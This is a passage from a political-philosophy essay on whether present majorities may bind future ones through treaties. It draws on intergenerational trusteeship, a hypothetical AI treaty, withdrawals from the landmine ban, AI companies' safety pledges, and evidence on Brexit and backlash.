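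A harder objection is that nobody knows what later people will want. They may not care for national parks or need renewable fuel. Thompson answers that this uncertainty is a reason to protect their ability to decide. He wants present citizens to act as trustees only of later people's democratic process, not their welfare more broadly. Under the less demanding of his two versions, each generation must leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. He adapts this from John Locke's rule that a person may take land if enough, and as good, remains for others. Under the more demanding version, each generation should give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own.

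Trusteeship also avoids the non-identity problem. A major energy policy changes which people are born, so those who later live with its results cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Under trusteeship, the duty to keep the democratic process working holds no matter who is born, because it is not owed to particular individuals.

This gives present voters only a narrow power over later ones. Thompson accepts that earlier majorities may sometimes constrain later ones, since a complete ban would rule out even constraints that later majorities would welcome. But he allows only constraints that a majority needs to reach a settled and informed judgement. A rule against abolishing elections would easily meet this test. Country A's AI treaty would meet it only if leaving the treaty endangered self-government. Fear of falling behind economically outside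 the project would not be enough.

Thompson's proposed institutions, which he presents as speculative, are also mild. An independent commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens could suspend a government measure that seriously threatened later citizens' democratic capacity, but could overrule it only with a court's agreement. Governments would have to publish "posterity impact statements" for measures that might weaken that capacity, and show that nothing less restrictive would have worked at reasonable cost. Opponents of a treaty could use these institutions as readily as its supporters. The trustees would hear complaints that the present government has unduly limited the discretion of future majorities, and Thompson lists entrenched prohibitions among the ways one generation can weaken the next.

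González-Ricoy's survey, *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, distinguishes two kinds of device. Constraining devices bind elected officials to a rule, such as a constitutional duty to protect the environment or a tax reserved for one purpose. Insulating devices move decisions to unelected officials, such as central bankers or a commissioner for future generations. A treaty that fixes limits is a constraining device, and if it also creates a powerful governing board, it is an insulating device too.

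González-Ricoy thinks constraining devices generally do better than independent bodies, because not having to face elections does not make an official care about the future. He cites survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews in which constraining rules affected support for long-term investment, but giving authority to an independent body had no observable effect. Voters apparently found it hard to predict what independent officials would do with the money. This modestly supports treaties with plain limits over treaties that leave everything to a board.

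Later people cannot authorise anyone to act for them. González-Ricoy compares them to an unconscious patient, whose interests a doctor may protect without consent. The comparison works best for interests that nobody doubts, since a doctor may stop the patient's bleeding but should not choose the patient's career. Similarly, one reply in the survey holds that entrenched rules hardly threaten later generations' freedom if they protect only basic needs, which change little over time. González-Ricoy accepts that this reduces the difficulty but does not remove it, because later voters still could not easily change the rules.

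### Technology that forecloses choices without a vote

González-Ricoy argues that existing arrangements need justification as much as new ones do, because they too can damage later people's interests. This applies to the absence of a binding treaty, which opponents of such a treaty often treat as neutral, as though each generation would then stay free. If a company let anyone download an AI system that turned out to help people make biological weapons, there would be thousands of copies within days. Nobody would have voted on the release, and no later parliament could reverse it, whereas Country A's treaty ends after 15 years.

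Cooperation between generations is also a problem. Oren Perez, in his Verfassungsblog article on commitment devices, describes AI safety, climate change and defence against asteroids as problems that successive governments have to keep working on. Each generation is tempted to leave the burden to the next. If voters expect their successors to give up, they may see no point in taking it on now, so a commitment that binds later governments may persuade the present one to start.

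However, nearly every policy permanently closes off some option. Parliaments could not undo the invention of the railway or the internet, but they have been able to regulate both. An irreversible technology binds later voters as a treaty does only if it also takes away their means of responding. Supporters of a treaty have to show that the technology would do this and that the treaty would stop it. If five states renounce a dangerous AI system and a sixth builds it, the treaty restricts the five electorates without protecting them from the system.

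### When binding is worth its cost

Invented numbers can illustrate how high the stakes have to be to justify binding. Suppose a majority wants to leave a treaty that restricts a dangerous technology, and the probability that the restriction is warranted is 0.3. If it is warranted, leaving adds a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm, an expected loss of 20 units. If it is not, a country held to the treaty loses whatever it would have gained by leaving, including the value of letting the majority have its way.

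Binding therefore prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. If being wrongly bound causes a loss of *c*, binding also causes an average loss of 0.7 × *c*. It is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6. So it can make sense to hold a country to a restriction that is probably unnecessary, but if being wrongly bound would cause a loss of 12, the country should be free to leave.

A real lock stops only some exits. In the table, an exit from a warranted restriction counts as dangerous, and an exit from an unwarranted one counts as sensible. The last two columns give the average gain per exit that would have happened without the lock.

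| Lock | Dangerous exits prevented | Sensible exits prevented | Gain if *c* is 5 | Gain if *c* is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every exit | 100% | 100% | 2.5 | −2.4 |
| Blocks half of all exits | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | −1.2 |
| Blocks mainly dangerous exits | 80% | 30% | 3.75 | 2.3 |
| Provokes one extra exit for every five | −20% | −20% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Weakening a lock that treats all exits alike halves both the gain in one column and the loss in the other, but does not make a bad restriction good. A lock that mostly stops dangerous exits can make a bad restriction good. For example, it might let Country A stop paying for the joint project but still forbid it to build a system that all five members considered too dangerous. A lock that drives states out early reverses the result, doing harm where the treaty was worth keeping and helping only where the country would have been better off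 outside.

Waiting can also distinguish the two kinds of exit. Suppose each year of being wrongly bound is a loss of 1, and research will settle within two years whether the danger is real. If voters will act on the answer, a two-year delay saves the same 6 and loses only 1.4 on average, while a twelve-year lock loses 8.4. Irreversibility therefore supports a pause before a dangerous exit much more clearly than it supports a long minimum term, at least when better evidence is coming.

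These calculations don't settle whether binding future governments is legitimate, since a benevolent dictator could make the same ones. Something like the trusteeship principle is needed to explain why the result should bind a majority that disagrees. The calculations are also easy to manipulate. Valuing the catastrophe at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 raises the break-even loss to voters from about 8.6 to about 8,600, so almost no loss would be large enough to outweigh the treaty's benefits.

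### How far experts disagree about AI

The probability of 0.3 matters as much as the size of the loss. At 0.1, binding would be worthwhile only if the harm from being wrongly bound were less than 2.2, while at 0.6 the limit would be 30. Two parties who disagreed only about this probability could therefore reasonably take opposite views of a restriction with a harm of 10.

Experts disagree widely about how soon AI will reach advanced capabilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of people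 with strong forecasting records about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The forecasters' median year was 2047.

These forecasts describe different events, and Clark's company has an interest in people taking its technology seriously. The slower forecasts are also open to doubt, because the same institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

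The gap between these forecasts matters for how long a treaty should last. If Country A's 15-year project began in 2027, it would end in 2042. If the experts' median date is right, the treaty would restrict voters for its whole term and lapse eight years before general AI arrived. If Clark's estimate is right, the decisive step would probably come before Country A's first election in year 4, so the right to give notice from year 10 would hardly matter. Neither forecast gives a good reason for a fixed 15-year term.

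People who agree that a technology is dangerous can still disagree about how fast to develop it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Both men run companies that build advanced AI, so both are well informed. When informed people disagree, a treaty that binds the next majority enforces one side's estimate of the risk. That is still defensible if the other side accepts that the danger is serious and disputes only its size, but much less so if a narrow majority imposes a fear that its opponents do not share.

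### Emergencies, errors and new dangers

A government that expects to lose the next election has a reason to describe its programme as protection against catastrophe. The philosopher Anja Karnein, quoted by González-Ricoy, warns that officials may find speaking for future generations "a convenient and self-righteous way" to avoid their duties to people alive now. People who do not yet exist cannot contradict them. The asset freezes after the September 2001 attacks showed that an emergency can quickly displace ordinary safeguards even for people alive today.

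Joining a treaty does not prove that there is a shared danger either. Using a mathematical model of environmental agreements, Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, find that a government with a time-inconsistency problem may join solely to commit its successors, even if joining does not change what other countries do. Voters should therefore ask to see the evidence of danger. That evidence would be more convincing if the opposition had access to it during the negotiations and reached a similar view. Perez also wants stricter deliberation before any lock-in, with explicit attention to later generations' interests.

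An honest government can still be wrong. An AI treaty might limit the computing power developers may use to train a system, and the limit might become useless within a few years if developers learn to train equally capable systems with far less. The limit might also block research that would have made AI safer. Perez warns that lock-in can preserve inefficient arrangements or undemocratic institutions long after people have recognised them as such.

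In González-Ricoy's account, clear, rigid rules reassure people that the promised benefits will arrive, but they adapt badly to new information. Giving officials discretion makes it easier to adapt, but also makes it easier for them to evade the rule. One proposal would tie carbon limits in advance to findings in climate science, which no government controls. This would be harder to copy in AI policy, which has no comparably settled measure of danger.

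The most serious possibility is that the restriction itself causes a catastrophe. In the calculation above, binding stops being worthwhile once the harm from being wrongly bound exceeds about 8.6. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1,000, a 0.9% chance that an unnecessary restriction causes one is enough to cancel the whole benefit. A joint AI project could carry such a risk, because it would give one organisation control of a very powerful technology, and somebody might seize that organisation. The same worry arises in defence policy, where it recently led five countries to leave a treaty.

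### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person steps on or touches them. Members promise never to use them "under any circumstances" and may make no reservations. The case for the ban resembles the argument from irreversible harm on a smaller scale, because mines keep killing long after a war ends. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84% of them civilians. Croatia, whose war ended in 1995, finished clearing its known minefields only in March 2026.

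A member of the Mine Ban Treaty can leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. But if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The drafters had good reason for this rule, since states are most tempted to lay mines when they are at war.

In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the convention banning antipersonnel mines. According to ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*, they argued that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries joined. Finland followed. All five countries border Russia, which never signed the convention and has used mines widely in Ukraine.

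Four parliaments voted by wide margins to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines. Lithuania's voted 107 to none, with three abstentions (LRT, 2025), Latvia's 66 to 14 (*Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, The Baltic Times, 2025), and Finland's 157 to 18 (*Finland’s lawmakers vote to leave land mine treaty*, AP). In Estonia, 81 of the 101 members supported leaving (Sytas, *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty*, 2025). The three Baltic states were out by the end of 2025, and Finland and Poland by late February 2026. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), this is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

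Both sides could appeal to catastrophe here. Conquest by Russia would end Estonia's self-government, which is the kind of loss trusteeship is supposed to prevent. Estonia's foreign minister said in a ministry statement that leaving the mine ban treaty would give the armed forces more freedom to choose the weapons they need. The demining charity MAG acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours but objected to the indiscriminate harm that mines cause. The trusteeship principle cannot settle this disagreement, because it requires Estonians to preserve their successors' power to govern themselves, and whether mines help to do that is a military question.

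The evidence on that question is mixed. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, a briefing for an Estonian security institute, say that dense Russian minefields played a significant role in blunting Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which suggests that mines can help a defender. They also accept that self-destructing mines sometimes fail to self-destruct, so the risk to civilians never disappears. A parliament that expects an invasion could weigh these facts differently from one that does not, without either being short-sighted.

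Delval and Rogers argue that Ukraine's difficulty in leaving the convention helps to explain why the five others left while they still lawfully could. Ukraine is a member and has been at war, so it could not lawfully withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Delval and Rogers read its defence as an appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, and doubt that this could succeed, because the convention's whole purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war. According to Abramson, the other members replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension.

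If that is right, a lock meant to hold states during a war gave them a reason to leave in peacetime, like the lock in the last row of the table. But the explanation is only partly convincing. The governments cited the threat from Russia, and mines take time to make. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that leaving would let the country start planning to reintroduce mines. That October, Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reported that Finland was moving to restart production. A government that wanted mines ready for a war would have had to leave well beforehand even without the wartime rule.

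A stricter treaty might not have kept these states in for long. If the convention had set a minimum term running until 2035, it would have held at least four parliaments to a ban that large majorities regarded as a threat to their country's survival. Some of them might have tried to suspend the treaty, as Ukraine did. But the ban still has 162 members, according to Global Rift, so most states have kept a commitment they could drop at six months' notice.

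### Pledges that nobody can enforce

Supporters of binding can answer that unenforceable promises do even worse. Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of its AI systems if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge therefore no longer applied when it would have been hardest to keep, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

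This looks like the lapse that pre-commitment is meant to prevent, but it may not have been one, because a company can honestly conclude that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. Competition also doesn't rule out all restraint. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, had shelved a planned release after internal tests. But OpenAI made that decision itself, about one product, and remained free to reverse it.

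States have also abandoned commitments that an ordinary majority could remove. Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to delay bills that might harm them, and discontinued the office after one term. Hungary set up a similar office in 2008 and downgraded it in 2012. According to González-Ricoy, such bodies are fragile partly because the people they exist to protect cannot vote. Competition with other countries does not seem to have caused these reversals. Some unentrenched bodies last longer. Britain's government could weaken the committee that monitors its climate targets through an ordinary law or a budget cut, but Perez thinks the government would suffer serious political damage if it did.

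Anthropic's case applies only partly to states. The company could rewrite its policy without a public vote, and falling behind its rivals could put it out of business. A state can survive falling behind, and its government usually has to defend a change of course in parliament. But a state that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage may feel even stronger competitive pressure than a company does.

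More importantly, states can make their restraint mutual. Anthropic's pledge bound only Anthropic, so its rivals could get further ahead the longer the company kept it. A treaty that puts the same limits on every serious competitor, and lets each check on the others, removes much of the reason to break it. Making the treaty harder for voters to leave does not restrain a competitor outside it. Russia never joined the landmine ban, and its neighbours left for much the same reason that Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge, even though the ban was a binding treaty.

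## What Brexit shows about backlash

Estonia and its neighbours left the landmine ban because their parliaments had come to think it dangerous. Critics of entrenchment are often thinking of a different kind of exit, in which voters turn against a commitment because it binds them. If this happens often, making a commitment hard to leave could cause it to end sooner. Political scientists call this reaction backlash when organised opponents attack the commitment or institution itself, not just a particular decision. The best-known example is Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union.

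The theory that binding causes backlash has five steps:

1. A government accepts an international commitment that removes a policy option.
2. Parties go on promising that option because it is popular.
3. A party wins office and fails to deliver.
4. Voters blame the commitment as well as the party.
5. A challenger offers to leave and wins over the disappointed.

The sequence can stop at any step. Parties might promise something else, or voters might blame only the party or lose interest in politics. The commitment would then survive, though not necessarily because voters approved of it.

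### The promise to cut net migration

In January 2010 David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, told the BBC that a Conservative government would cut net migration (immigration minus emigration) to the "tens of thousands" a year. Many voters were worried about immigration, and the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted to leave the EU, was competing for Conservative votes. The Conservatives put the target in their manifesto and took office that May in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. But the EU treaties gave citizens of other member states the right to come to Britain to work, so a British government could not cap their numbers.

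For *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, their book on globalisation and campaign promises, Thomson and Schneider (2026) interviewed seven politicians, officials and advisers about what happened next. The government capped skilled migration from outside the EU, set a minimum income for residents who wanted to bring in a foreign spouse, and acted against bogus colleges. Net migration fell for a time but then rose to 336,000 just before the 2015 election, compared with 246,000 in 2010. Theresa May, the minister responsible, said that EU migration had "blown us off course".

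The treaties were only one obstacle to the government's immigration target. In Thomson and Schneider's figures for 2010, 70% of immigrants came from outside the EU, so the government would have missed its target even if it had stopped all immigration from inside. Employers also resisted. An official advisory committee received more than 400 responses about the proposed cap, and of those it quoted, only one supported it. Foreign banks warned that they would move jobs abroad. India objected during trade talks, and ministers dropped their planned limits on transfers of staff within companies. Fewer Britons were emigrating, partly because the weak pound made living abroad expensive, and this also raised net migration.

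The EU's share of migration grew later. According to the Migration Observatory's *Migration ten years after the EU referendum*, EU membership was a major reason for the rise in net migration, and EU citizens made up three-quarters of non-British net migration in 2016. The 2010 figure counts only arrivals, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that free movement was a secondary obstacle to Cameron's promise when he made it and a serious one by the referendum.

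It is also unclear how far the treaties excuse the party. People who helped to draft the pledge told Thomson and Schneider that the leadership sincerely thought the target achievable. Prospect's *The folly of the tens of thousands migration pledge* dismissed the pledge as a "characteristically lazy political gimmick". Politicians have an obvious reason to say that they meant a promise they broke, but the government spent years on unpopular measures to meet this one. Still, the party knew about free movement in 2010, and the advisory committee warned that year that EU rules and unpredictable emigration might put the target out of reach. The party is therefore responsible for at least some of the disappointment.

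Some of the blame did reach the EU. Vince Cable, a Liberal Democrat minister who opposed the target, said in his interview that it had made "abundantly clear to the British public what the problem was: the European Union". UKIP's share of the vote rose from 3% in 2010 to nearly 13% in 2015. The failure of the pledge may help to explain why Cameron lost the referendum on EU membership, but it cannot explain why he promised one. He made that promise in January 2013, when net migration was below its 2010 level and he still had more than two years to meet the target.

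The years after Brexit provide a further test. Free movement ended on 31 December 2020, and British ministers could then set the rules for almost every kind of migrant. Official estimates put net migration above 900,000 in the year to mid-2023, nearly three times the figure that had embarrassed Cameron. Refugees from Ukraine and arrivals from Hong Kong were part of the reason, but employers and universities were also recruiting many more people from outside the EU. Net migration fell to about 200,000 in the year to June 2025, after governments of both main parties had tightened the rules. According to the Migration Policy Institute, promises like Cameron's have become a regular part of British politics whichever party is in office. The Conservatives had dropped the "tens of thousands" target in 2019, so these later governments did not break his pledge. But the figures suggest that freedom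 from the treaties would not have been enough for him to keep it.

### Broken promises in twelve countries

Thomson and Schneider chose the migration pledge because it was a clear case of a broken promise in a very open economy, so it can illustrate their theory but not confirm it. For the general pattern, they used data from the Comparative Pledges Project, a network of researchers who identify checkable promises in party manifestos and investigate whether the government carried them out. The data on governing parties cover 7,770 promises in twelve countries, made before 57 governments were formed between the 1970s and the 2010s. The researchers judged that parties had at least partly fulfilled 61% of these promises. The figure was 86% for parties governing alone in Britain and 57% for parties in Dutch coalitions.

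The study compared each manifesto's record with the country's score on an index of economic globalisation. The index combines actual flows of trade and money with the legal side of openness, such as tariffs, regulations and trade agreements. After allowing for other influences, the study found that governing parties kept a smaller share of their promises in more open economies, and that the effect was larger for centre-left parties. *Globalization and Promissory Representation* (Schneider and Thomson 2023), an earlier article, had found the same negative effect. The raw figures show no steady decline over the decades, even though economies became more open. The study attributes this to the many other things that affect promise-keeping, such as whether a party has to share power.

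An especially important finding for the theory of backlash is that actual flows had a stronger effect than legal openness when the two were measured separately. A foreign recession can cut tax revenue and ruin a spending promise even if no treaty forbids the spending. There is good evidence that promises are harder to keep in an open economy, but it is much less clear how much of the difficulty comes from being legally bound.

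Thomson and Schneider analysed 69 elections in fourteen countries between 1977 and 2015 to see how voters react to broken promises. Governing parties lost an average of 4.6 percentage points from one election to the next. In their model, a party that had kept all its promises would lose almost nothing, one that had broken about 40% would lose about 5 points, and one that had broken them all would lose 15. The penalty was statistically clear only in countries with at least average economic openness. Thomson and Schneider think that voters in open economies know their government has limited influence over growth and jobs, so they judge it more by whether it kept its promises. That is plausible, but 69 elections are not many for this comparison. Economies also opened up in the same decades that many voters were losing their attachment to a party, which could have made them quicker to punish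 governments.

An online experiment with 1,407 Americans in 2024 gave firmer evidence about cause and effect. Each person read about a fictional candidate for a state legislature who shared their party and their view of tax breaks for large companies. The candidate promised to act on that view, won, and then either kept or broke the promise. Half the respondents also read that something abroad had made the promise harder to keep. For opponents of the tax breaks, it was companies moving to countries with lower taxes, and for supporters, it was a global downturn. Everyone then rated the politician from 0 (dislike) to 10 (like).

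| What respondents learned | Average rating if he kept the promise | Average rating if he broke it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about events abroad | 6.75 | 4.37 | 2.38 |
| Events abroad had made the promise harder to keep | 6.65 | 4.81 | 1.84 |

The excuse reduced the penalty by nearly a quarter, but most of it remained. Thomson and Schneider conclude that voters expect politicians to think about global constraints before they make a promise. However, the experiment did not test an important part of the theory of backlash, which is whether voters who are angry with a party also turn against the commitment behind the failure. It measured what people thought of the politician, and no treaty prevented him from keeping his promise. The book cites research by the political scientists Sara Hobolt and James Tilley, who found that voters tend to punish the EU when national governments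 blame it for unpopular policies. This is some evidence that voters do turn against the commitment, although the policies were not mainly broken promises.

Voters and parties can also respond in ways that never lead to exit. Many of the French people interviewed for the same research, who had voted for the Socialist government that abandoned its economic programme in the early 1980s, described a loss of trust that still affected how they saw mainstream parties decades later. In 293 English-language manifestos from six countries, parties in open economies made as many promises as parties elsewhere but worded them more vaguely. A further part of the experiment showed that voters are more forgiving when a politician breaks a vague promise. An international commitment could therefore weaken voters' control over policy for years without provoking any campaign to leave. This may be worse for democracy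 than open backlash, because voters who cannot tell what a party has promised cannot hold it to account.

### Why people voted to leave

Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 by 52% to 48%, the same margin by which Country A's parliament approved its AI treaty. In *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday… and why*, the Conservative peer and pollster Ashcroft (2016) surveyed 12,369 people after they had voted and asked for the most important reason for their vote. Among Leave voters, 49% chose the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK, and 33% chose control over immigration and borders. A further 13% said remaining would give Britain no choice about how the EU expanded its membership or powers, and only 6% chose trade and the economy.

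About six in ten Leave voters therefore gave a reason about who makes decisions, without mentioning any particular policy. This is the most direct evidence that being bound mattered to voters in itself. But respondents chose from a short list, after a campaign whose main slogan was "Take Back Control". Someone who mostly wanted less immigration could easily have picked the first answer, since decisions about immigration are decisions about the UK. The Independent reported that Ashcroft had weighted the sample to match the referendum result, which makes it more representative but cannot show whether people knew or admitted their real reasons.

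The consent claim does not easily explain how different age groups voted on Brexit. Britain held a referendum on membership in 1975, when 67% voted to stay. Anyone who voted then was at least 59 by 2016, and Ashcroft found that 60% of people aged 65 or over voted to leave. Among those aged 18 to 24, who had never had a vote on membership, 73% voted to remain. The strongest opposition to membership therefore came from an age group in which many people had been asked about it before. They could fairly answer that the organisation they accepted in 1975 was much narrower than the one they left, and that no British government had held a referendum on the treaties that enlarged its powers.

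Other explanations put less weight on the treaties. Identity mattered. In England, 39% of Leave voters called themselves English rather than British, or more English than British, compared with 18% of Remain voters. Ashcroft also found that 58% of Leave voters thought life in Britain had got worse over the previous 30 years, while 73% of Remain voters thought it had got better. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Brexit vote explained* stresses the "double whammy" of having few qualifications and living in a place with few opportunities.

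Economists have tried to isolate causes of the Leave vote by comparing places. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that support for leaving was higher in regions whose industries had faced more competition from Chinese imports. Thiemo Fetzer found that support for UKIP, and later for leaving, grew more in areas where the government's welfare cuts after 2010 were deeper, and argued that Remain could have won without those cuts. Both results can be true, because the vote was so close that anything that shifted two voters in a hundred to the other side could have decided it.

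Studies that compare places show why some people were readier than others to vote against the EU, but they cannot show how many would still have done so if the EU had bound Britain less. The EU treaties applied equally throughout the United Kingdom, so they alone cannot explain why almost 54% of voters in England chose to leave and only 38% in Scotland. But if resentment of EU rules had raised the Leave vote by five points everywhere, a comparison of regions would not detect it.

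### A treaty with an exit

British voters were reacting to a form of binding that was light compared with a ten-year minimum term or a survival clause, which matters to anyone designing a new agreement. Since 2009 the EU treaties have had an exit clause, Article 50, which lets a member leave two years after giving notice, sooner if the two sides conclude a withdrawal agreement, or later if all the members agree. Britain gave notice in March 2017, asked for more time, and left in January 2020. While it was still negotiating, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain could revoke its notice unilaterally and stay.

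Parliament had also tried to give voters more control over new commitments through the European Union Act 2011, which required a referendum before a British government could agree to treaty changes that transferred further powers to the EU. No government ever held a referendum under the Act. It didn't cover powers that Britain had transferred long before, including those over free movement, so it met the demand for scrutiny of future treaties but not the demand to be able to revise existing ones.

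Brexit is therefore poor evidence that long minimum terms cause backlash, since Britain had no such term. It does show that a right to withdraw is not enough to prevent backlash. Voters could leave the EU, but they could not stay in it and change the rule many of them disliked. When Cameron asked the other members for changes before the referendum, they offered in February 2016 to let Britain restrict benefits for newly arrived EU workers, but not to let it cap their numbers. Britain then faced the same kind of choice as Canada did under the drug conventions, between keeping one unpopular obligation and giving up everything else.

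A temporary cap on immigration might have kept Britain in the EU. It might have won over some of the third of Leave voters who named immigration and borders, and Remain needed less than 4% of the Leave vote to change sides. But voters who wanted decisions about the UK to be taken in the UK would probably have seen a cap that needed permission from 27 other governments as another example of outside control.

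Brexit can also count as a success for the exit clause. A majority voted to leave, two general elections followed, and Britain left lawfully and peacefully, although not quickly. Without the clause, the government would have had to choose between ignoring the voters and breaking the treaty.

### How leaving bound later governments

Leaving the EU required Britain to make new commitments. Under the Withdrawal Agreement, in force since February 2020, Britain pays its share of spending that the EU agreed to while Britain was a member. EU citizens who had settled in Britain keep their right to live there, as do Britons who had settled in the EU. Special trade rules for Northern Ireland avoid a customs border with Ireland, and the region's assembly votes periodically on whether most of them should continue. Much of this follows from the reliance argument, because people had moved and governments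 had made budgets on the assumption that Britain would remain a member. The Withdrawal Agreement has no general termination clause. To leave the EU treaties, which allowed exit on two years' notice, British voters had to accept an agreement that a later government may have no lawful way to leave without the EU's consent. Either side can end the later, separate trade agreement with a year's notice.

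The government that signed the Withdrawal Agreement was the first to try to get out of parts of it. Boris Johnson won the election of December 2019 on a promise to carry out his deal with the EU. Nine months later his government introduced the Internal Market Bill, which would have let ministers override some of the deal's terms on Northern Ireland. A minister told the House of Commons that the Bill would break international law in a "specific and limited way". Parliament had the power under British law to pass it, but the House of Lords voted to remove the clauses that overrode the deal, and the EU began legal proceedings. The government dropped those clauses in December 2020, after agreeing with the EU on how to apply the Northern Ireland terms.

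No election took place between the signing and the Bill, so later voters were not rejecting an inherited commitment. The episode looks more like the lapse at signing described earlier, in which a government accepts a treaty for its immediate benefits and dislikes the obligations when they take effect. Johnson got an exit and an election victory within weeks, but he also had to accept checks on goods moving within the United Kingdom. Protecting voters against this kind of mistake required more scrutiny before ratification. Parliament passed the act that implemented the Withdrawal Agreement within about six weeks of the election.

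In May 2025 Keir Starmer's government made further commitments. It agreed to keep British waters open to EU fishing boats until 2038, a period that must include at least two general elections. It also agreed to negotiate a deal on food standards under which Britain would follow EU rules as they changed. The "Farage clause" discussed earlier, which would make a future British government pay if it quit, exists partly because of Brexit. The EU wanted a stronger guarantee because it had seen one British majority leave and had reason to fear that another would. Supporters of backlash seldom consider that partners who have watched a country leave may ask its next government to bind its successors more tightly.

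Many British voters now regret leaving the EU. In a YouGov poll of July 2025, 54% supported rejoining, but only 36% did if Britain had to give up its old exemptions, such as the one from adopting the euro. Every member state would have to consent to Britain rejoining, and they may well refuse to restore those exemptions. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that ruled out rejoining even the EU's single market or customs union.

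Leaving was therefore an entrenched decision too. Britain left on a narrow majority, but it could not rejoin without the agreement of 27 other states, even if a much larger majority wanted to. By the tenth anniversary of the referendum, nobody under 28 had been old enough to vote in it. People in that age group can make the consent claim against Brexit as easily as an earlier generation could make it against membership. The revision claim is more complicated here, because rejoining depends on other countries' freedom to choose their partners, which no rule of British democracy could remove.

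### Withdrawals from other organisations

Brexit attracted a lot of attention, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found no recent increase in withdrawals from formal intergovernmental organisations, even though there are now far more organisations to leave. Their dataset, which they compiled mainly from news reports, contains 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw, and about half of those that leave an organisation later return.

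In their account, withdrawal is often a bargaining move. A state whose policy preferences have drifted from those of other members has trouble getting its way by ordinary means, so it threatens to leave. States that are losing power have a particular reason to do this soon, while they still have influence. Such cases have little to do with voters who feel trapped. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained better terms on the cost of foreign mail, and stayed.

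Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report two results that count against a general theory of backlash. They found no systematic link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist government, and they did not find that states left organisations with strong enforcement more often than other organisations. The first result is disputed, since the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi found in 2022 that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawals. The second is hard to interpret because states choose what they join. A government that expects its voters to resent a strict court may never accept one, or may insist on an easy exit. The states inside strict organisations would then be those least likely to leave, and a similar rate of withdrawal would not prove that strict obligations cause no backlash.

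Counting withdrawals also misses opposition that stops short of exit. A state can remain a member but withhold its contributions or block an institution's work, as the United States did by refusing to approve new appeal judges at the World Trade Organization. The data also do not cover the most recent events. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the list unprecedented, but point out that only a handful were formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belonged, and that it kept its seat in the most powerful ones.

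One state's exit doesn't usually lead others to leave, but it can when the state is powerful. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries followed by 2017. No other member has followed Britain out of the EU, though in 2016 many people expected it. Marine Le Pen's party in France had campaigned for a vote on membership but dropped the idea after losing the 2017 presidential election.

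The political scientist Stefanie Walter surveyed people in the other 27 member states while Britain was negotiating its exit. She found that people who thought Britain would do well outside were more inclined to want their own country to leave, and those who thought it would do badly were less inclined. Since the negotiations went badly for Britain, deterrence was probably the stronger effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite her work for the view that a damaging exit can discourage other countries from leaving. In a chapter of their earlier book, *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), they argue that leaving also damages a state's reputation, because other governments and investors treat membership as a promise.

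Deterrence makes it harder to read the low rate of withdrawal as a sign of consent. A Dutch or Italian voter who dislikes an EU rule may have decided to tolerate it after watching Britain spend more than three years getting out. She may also have learned that her country gained more from membership than she had realised, which is a good reason to change her mind. Her country stays in either case, so the withdrawal rate alone does not show whether voters support membership or are deterred by the difficulty of leaving.

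## What trade and investment agreements show about backlash

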